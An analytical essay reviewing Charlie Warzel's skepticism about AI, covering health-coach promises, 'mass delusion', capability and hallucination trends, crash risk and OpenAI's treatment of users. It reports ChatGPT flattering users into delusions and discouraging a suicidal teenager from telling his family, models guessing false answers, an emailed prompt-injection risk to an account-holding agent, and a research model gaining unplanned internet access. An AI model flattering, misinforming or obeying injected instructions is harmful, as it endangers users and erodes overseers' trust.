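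This is a strong objection to Thrive AI Health. The founders promised to improve health outcomes, but did not say by how much or by when. They could therefore respond to any delay by saying the coach was still coming, and to poor results by saying the next model would be better. They could easily have made a testable claim. Thrive Global's new test includes HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over about 90 days. The founders could have predicted in 2024 that people with diabetes who used the coach for a year would lower their HbA1c by a stated amount compared with people who did not. Nobody could have called that forecast blind faith, even though it might well have failed.

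A dated forecast answers Warzel's objection only if its author also says what would count as failure and accepts the result. In her article, Huffington quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks it will be possible to cure most human disease in roughly five to ten years. She also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said that AI could help cure all disease "maybe within the next decade or so". Amodei's forecast is easier to check, though "possible" leaves him some room if the cures don't arrive, and Hassabis's "maybe" leaves him much more.

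Warzel conceded that many of the models had improved, as the companies had said they would. Someone who has watched image generators learn to draw hands can reasonably expect further progress by extrapolation, without relying on faith. But that improvement is almost no evidence about whether a chatbot can reduce chronic disease.

Skeptics can also keep changing what evidence they would accept. Warzel ended the essay by warning of "salvation that may never come", but he gave no date either, and he named no result that would change his mind. His argument supports withholding belief but gives no reason to think the promises are false. It also leaves out the simpler moral point that even a certain future improvement does not help someone who gets bad medical advice today.

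The religious comparison is vivid, but it provides less evidence than it seems to. The former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered a church devoted to worshipping "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", as Epstein recounts in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. The Social Science Research Council has published a comparison between AI forecasts and millenarian prophecies, which describe a corrupt present and then foretell a great upheaval. Huffington's pitch started similarly when she told Warzel that the health system was broken and millions were suffering. But most campaigns for reform start this way, including many that succeeded.

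### What does he mean by "mass delusion"?

A year later Warzel wrote about how all this affected people who had never invested in AI or worked on it. *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event* (Warzel, 2025), published in The Atlantic on 18 August, begins with the former CNN anchor Jim Acosta interviewing a chatbot on Substack. The chatbot imitated the voice of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager killed in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. His parents had helped to create it, and it called for gun control. Its answers sounded like a press release, the animation was stiff, and its voice rose to a shriek when it was meant to sound excited.

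Warzel was disgusted with Acosta and angry at the companies that sell such tools, but he would not condemn the parents. Oliver's mother spent hours talking to the bot and loved hearing it say "I love you, Mommy". Warzel wondered how many people must have agreed that the interview was a good idea. He thought his mixture of shock, confusion and ambivalence was the defining emotion of the generative AI era.

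Warzel uses the language of madness for several conditions, not just the false public belief that the essay's title suggests. His evidence for them varies.

Some people have suffered delusions in the ordinary medical sense. Warzel mentions users who had breakdowns or were involuntarily committed to hospital after forming relationships with chatbots. These cases are serious, but he doesn't estimate how common they are, and they can't support a claim about the masses.

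Most of the essay is about disorientation. The people Warzel describes feel that they are losing their minds because the world no longer makes sense to them, not because they have accepted a false belief. He overheard a man at a farmers' market joke that AI can't grow blueberries, and a woman at an airport say that she had asked ChatGPT about makeup. They struck him as resigned. In a poll he cites, 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which sounds more like wariness than mass delusion.

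Warzel blames much of the confusion on how AI leaders talk. He quotes Altman telling the comedian Theo Von that data centers might cover much of the world or go into space, perhaps as a vast sphere around the solar system. "We're stumbling through this," Altman added. Warzel asks what someone listening on the way to the grocery store was supposed to make of it. Lichtenberg (2025), who covered the same interview for Fortune, thought it felt at times like staring into the void, but also reported that Altman agreed with nearly all of Von's doubts, so his remarks could be candid as well as unsettling.

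Warzel also jokes that generative AI offers "psychosis-as-a-service" to people convinced that superintelligence is near. He says the rational response to that belief is probably some combination of building a bunker, quitting work and joining the cause. But this shows only that the belief has extreme consequences, and he would have to show that it is false to call it a delusion.

He comes closest to doing so near the end, where he asks what would happen if AI were neither a god nor vaporware but "good enough". Models might go on hallucinating and never become truly creative, yet still be useful enough to spread everywhere. Society would have damaged its schools, polluted the internet and tied its economy to a few companies, all for a technology that never fulfilled its grandest promises. Here the delusion is a collective misjudgment of what AI would deliver. Warzel presents this only as a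 possibility, so the title makes a much stronger claim than the argument does. It also depends on his view that there was "little compelling evidence" that models would evolve without a research breakthrough, a view that their progress since 2025 has badly weakened.

Warzel fears that people who argue constantly about a future superintelligence may neglect the fake images, job worries and dependent users in front of them. That could happen whether or not the superintelligence arrives, so his concern holds even if AI keeps improving. The headline spread more widely than this point did. Within days, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *"AI" skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025) listed it alongside warnings of a crash as a sign that opinion was turning.

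### The believers in San Francisco

Warzel returned to the believers in *What Do the People Building AI Believe?*, an episode of his podcast *Galaxy Brain* from 27 February 2026. His guest, Jasmine Sun, researches the AI scene by attending its parties and conferences and interviewing people off the record. The episode's summary includes the view that AI is spreading gradually through society, contrary to earlier predictions of a sudden takeover by self-improving machines, but it is unclear from the summary whether Warzel or Sun held this view.

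Sun's own opinions are clearer in a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026). She described a man at a conference who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after AGI arrived. He thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more. Sun added that she did not think this was the majority belief. Her evidence comes largely from private conversations that outsiders cannot check, but she has met far more of these people than most of their critics.

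Many of the researchers Sun met expect AI to displace workers on a huge scale, and some think it could kill everyone, according to Qureshi, who interviewed her. They are building it anyway. Sun also found a widespread belief that people who don't own shares in the leading AI companies will have no economic power in the future. She told 80,000 Hours that believers fear for their children as well as themselves. Faith in AGI gives people who think this way a reason to want equity, so an outsider can't easily tell believers from people who are there for the money.

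## Which of his doubts has later evidence supported?

Later evidence has supported Warzel's doubts about how OpenAI treats its users, but has gone against his doubts about what AI can do. It is still unclear whether the financial crash he warned of will happen. He changed his mind about AI tools in early 2026, months before the most striking results.

### Capability

In August 2025, Warzel wrote that models were unlikely to evolve without "some kind of quantum research leap". He was reacting partly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released. Altman had promised doctorate-level expertise on any topic, but early users found sloppy answers, arithmetic errors and failures of basic reasoning. Warzel also noticed that Altman had softened his predictions in a June blog post, writing that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Warzel took the post and the launch together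 as something like an admission that superintelligence was "still just a concept".

The disappointing launch was thin evidence about future models, because it showed only that one model had fallen short of its advertising. The industry had also changed its methods by then. Warzel's Atlantic colleague Matteo Wong later dated the change to 12 September 2024, eleven months before Warzel's essay. On that day, OpenAI announced a "reasoning model" trained to work through hard problems over long periods. Holmes (2026) shared Wong's article with a mailing list in *P(doom) rising*.

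Two months after the essay, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%, which seemed to support Warzel. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. Agents still fall short on most of the projects, so a client would have to check the work, but a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with Warzel's expectation.

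He had also asked what would happen if models never developed the "creative ingenuity" of human intelligence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. A computer checked every step, and the community behind Lean, the language of the proof, certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him, so the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. But a program that could only produce plausible text would have been little help with a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years.

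Warzel made an exception for a research leap but never said what would count as one. Someone could argue that reasoning models, or whatever produced the results of 2026, qualify. But if any improvement can count, no improvement could prove his prediction wrong.

### Hallucination

Later evidence better supports his other doubt in that passage, about whether models would ever stop hallucinating. The firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a false answer instead of declining. In November 2026 this "hallucination rate" was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

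These rates measure false answers as a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not as a share of all its answers. A model with a rate of 59% that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly gives about 12 false answers and declines to answer the other 8. A model with a rate of 4% that answers only 40 correctly gives two or three false answers and declines more than 50 times. The first model answers twice as many questions correctly, but its user has more false answers to catch.

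Warzel has been right so far to expect the problem to last. The gap between the companies suggests that the problem depends partly on how they train their models, so it may not be a permanent limit of the technology. But he was wrong to treat false statements and a lack of ingenuity as signs of the same weakness. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same autumn that one of its versions guessed on half the questions it could not answer.

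### How his own view moved

In December 2025 Warzel still had little use for chatbots. Introducing Galaxy Brain's *When Chatbots Break Our Minds, With Kashmir Hill* (2025), he said he didn't want them to write his prose and didn't trust them with research. He had recently asked one to help him build a simple blog. After an hour of mistakes the code worked, and the chatbot told him it was proud of him for sticking with it. He felt something like gratitude towards its personality, was "incredibly weirded out", and shut his laptop.

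By 20 February 2026, Warzel was describing coding agents as the first paradigm shift since chatbots. These programs carry out a series of tasks on a user's computer, such as clearing an inbox or booking a flight, and he thought they often did this quite well. In the Galaxy Brain episode *The AI-Panic Cycle* (2026), he told the technologist Anil Dash that he had used Anthropic's Claude Code on his blog and found it fascinating. He liked giving a computer computing tasks instead of asking a language model to imitate a therapist.

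Dash, who has been coding for 40 years, agreed that this was the first more than incremental advance in a long time. But he was alarmed by OpenClaw, which lets an agent use a person's passwords and accounts. Because the agent follows instructions in plain English, a stranger might be able to get the owner's bank details by emailing it and asking for them.

Warzel had come to respect the tools, but not the way their makers talked. Matt Shumer, an AI executive, had just published a post comparing the moment to February 2020, before Covid shut down much of the world. By X's count, it drew more than 83 million views in six days. Warzel thought Shumer was promoting an industry in which he had a stake, but accepted that the post drew on real fears about jobs. He also found it "nonsensical" that people who had set out to build a transformative technology should panic when it improved. Their panic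 is less strange than he made it sound, because people can work towards something for years and still be frightened when it arrives.

Three months later he extended his criticism to his own side. In *Chris Hayes on Calibrating Your AI Anxiety* (2026), an episode with the MS Now host Chris Hayes, he suggested half-seriously that everyone had "AI psychosis", including skeptics who refused to listen and waited for AI to pass. He borrowed the phrase "jagged frontier" for the way AI can be unexpectedly good at some tasks and bad at others. A programmer and a painter could therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI and both be right about their own work.

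Warzel still found it comforting that training could never give a model the experience of having a body, which he thought mattered more to human reasoning than most people acknowledged. Hayes was less sure that this limit was permanent, because engineers might put a model in a robot with cameras and other sensors. Hayes also pointed out that skeptics kept raising their standards as models met them, a criticism that applies to Warzel's earlier remarks about creative ingenuity.

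In June 2026, Warzel introduced the writer Cory Doctorow by telling listeners that the episode "isn't a case against the technology" but about the ideology behind it. In *How to Think About AI Before It's Too Late*, he complains that some critics seem unable to engage with AI's usefulness. He was interested in Doctorow's question of whom a tool serves and whom it is used against. Benchmark scores can't refute that kind of criticism, which makes his position stronger than it was in 2025 but also harder to test.

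### Money

The financial warning came between the two phases, in *Here's How the AI Crash Happens*, which Wong and Warzel published in The Atlantic in October 2025. In the opening, quoted in NextDraft's *Crash and Learn*, they described the American economy as being in "a sort of benevolent hostage situation". By one calculation, AI spending had accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Since ChatGPT's release, technology companies had grown from 22 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to roughly a third, while their share of the index's profits had hardly changed.

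The crash Wong and Warzel described starts when AI companies fail to deliver on their promises and technology stocks fall. This hurts hedge funds that bought those stocks with borrowed money. If a fund puts up $20 of its own and borrows $80, a 10% fall in prices wipes out half of its own money, and its lenders may demand repayment. The fund then has to sell quickly, which pushes prices down further and forces other funds to sell. The losses spread to pension funds, mutual funds and insurers, and as investors pull out of the market, the stocks of companies unrelated to AI fall too. They thought the damage could produce another major crash if it also brought down the private-equity firms that had invested in data centers.

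Each step is plausible, but the chain depends on how much debt there is and who holds it, which can be hard for outsiders to find out. Meta had just financed a data center through a separate company set up for the purpose, so that the full $27 billion of debt would not appear on Meta's balance sheet. Fortune (2025) reported that the debt paid 6.58%, close to what lenders demand from much riskier borrowers. An investor who looked only at Meta's accounts could underestimate how much depended on the project.

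Companies have gone on borrowing in complicated ways. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* estimated that specialist computing providers alone had about $35 billion in loans secured directly against AI chips and other assets. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a vehicle to raise another $35 billion, which it used to buy chips and lease them back for Anthropic's use. The chipmaker Nvidia had earlier agreed, in a $6.3 billion deal, to buy any data-center capacity that its customer CoreWeave could not sell, through early 2032. The deal reassures CoreWeave's lenders, but Nvidia would have to pay when demand for computing was weak and it was also selling fewer chips.

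The kind of crash they described had not happened by early December 2026. They expected trouble partly because AI revenues were modest compared with the investment, and that has changed for at least one company. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. It also had an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. Demand has been far stronger than skeptics expected, but the companies have made commitments that require it to keep growing.

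Wong and Warzel thought that even a technology good enough to repay the investment would probably wipe out countless jobs before people could adapt. Warzel told Hayes in May that this prospect kept him awake more than human extinction did. The two scenarios are powerful but leave out much in between, such as returns that disappoint some investors while workers adjust over many years. The overall forecast of "painful disruption" is also difficult to disprove, since they expected it from both success and failure.

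Hayes offered a more useful comparison with the railroads, which transformed the United States but also attracted so much capital that they went bust several times in the late nineteenth century. AI's progress since 2025 is a poor argument against a crash, because investors can lose a lot of money on a technology that works if they pay too much for it or build too early.

### Inevitability

In 2024 Warzel objected to the message that nobody could stop OpenAI, but two years later he was torn about it. He told Dash that AI might provoke a "meaningful and sustained backlash" of a kind social media never had, because joining Facebook had seemed harmless, while workers can see AI being forced on them. But he also mentioned the money going into the companies and the pressure from managers to use their products, and said, "I get so pessimistic about it."

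Dash did not expect American regulators to step in, but he did not think OpenAI had to fail for something better to succeed. He imagined a language model trained with consent, open to inspection by outside experts, and run with care for workers and the environment. He called this unlikely but possible, and recalled that it had once seemed impossible to get people to use a browser that Microsoft hadn't made. His proposal would address Warzel's old complaint about training data, though he did not explain who would pay for such a model.

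OpenAI has since shown that it can stop training, at least briefly. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, as Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its November account, "Managing frontier AI risk", also describes a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

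So the pace of development is a choice, even though the industry talks about it as inevitable. But OpenAI decided when to stop, for how long and on what terms to resume. That fits Warzel's original complaint that the public has no say. A pause the company can end whenever it likes does little to address that complaint. In the Hayes episode, he worried that people whose work AI had already transformed would make the decisions for everyone else, including painters with good reason to object.

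Hayes suggested the Federal Reserve and the Food and Drug Administration as models for regulation. Congress created these expert bodies to set interest rates and review new drugs under public authority, rather than doing that work itself. He admitted he did not know what the right system for AI would be. At least some of the public is receptive to one. Warzel cited an NBC News survey in which 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively, and local campaigns against data centers were growing.

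### Trust

When Warzel questioned Altman and Huffington about trust in 2024, he was thinking mainly about who would get users' data. The most serious harm reporters have documented since came from what ChatGPT told its users.

Kashmir Hill explained on Galaxy Brain how this happened. Before each update, OpenAI tests several versions of a model for intelligence and safety, and checks whether users like them. It had trained models on the kinds of responses users preferred, and found that people then used ChatGPT more. People like flattery, and in April 2025 the company released a version so fawning that users mocked it. OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to Hill, staff knew the previous version was also too flattering but left it in place, and a safer model did not arrive until August.

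Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company had "inadvertently" destabilized some users' minds. Hill told Warzel that OpenAI was monitoring conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress. The company hired its first full-time psychiatrist in March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

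One of the people Hill interviewed was Alan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto who spent three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a formula that could break encryption. She and a colleague showed parts of his 3,000-page transcript to the mathematician Terence Tao, who confirmed that the discovery wasn't real. Brooks stopped believing in it after he described it to Google's Gemini, which replied that the chance it was real was close to zero.

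The case partly confirms Warzel's August 2025 view that such breakdowns were the fault of obsequious models that present false information as true. He also assumed that the victims were vulnerable. Hill found that several had stable jobs and families and no history of mental illness, though loneliness and very long sessions seemed to contribute. She avoids the term "AI psychosis" and thinks addiction is the better description.

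The scale of the harm is harder to establish. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and that 0.15% discussed suicide. With 800 million weekly users, even these small shares amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed, because some people were already struggling when they turned to it.

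Some cases ended in death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, confided in ChatGPT about suicide for more than a month before he died in April 2025. ChatGPT sometimes gave him a crisis line but at other times discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI, which denies their accusations. The company told The New York Times that it takes these risks seriously and has "robust safeguards in place today". It has added parental controls and reminders to take a break. Experts who tested its newer models told Hill that they were better at recognizing distress, but less reliable when the signs emerged gradually over a long conversation.

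The incentive behind the problem may be harder to remove. OpenAI says it does not try to maximize the time people spend with ChatGPT, but Hill reported that its staff judged the product by how many users came back each day. She doubted a company could train a chatbot to bring people back every day without encouraging some to stay for eight hours.

State governments are now questioning whether OpenAI can be trusted. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole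 industry. The states can demand internal documents, which Warzel could not do when he interviewed Altman. Those documents may show how much the company knew while the flattering model was still in use.
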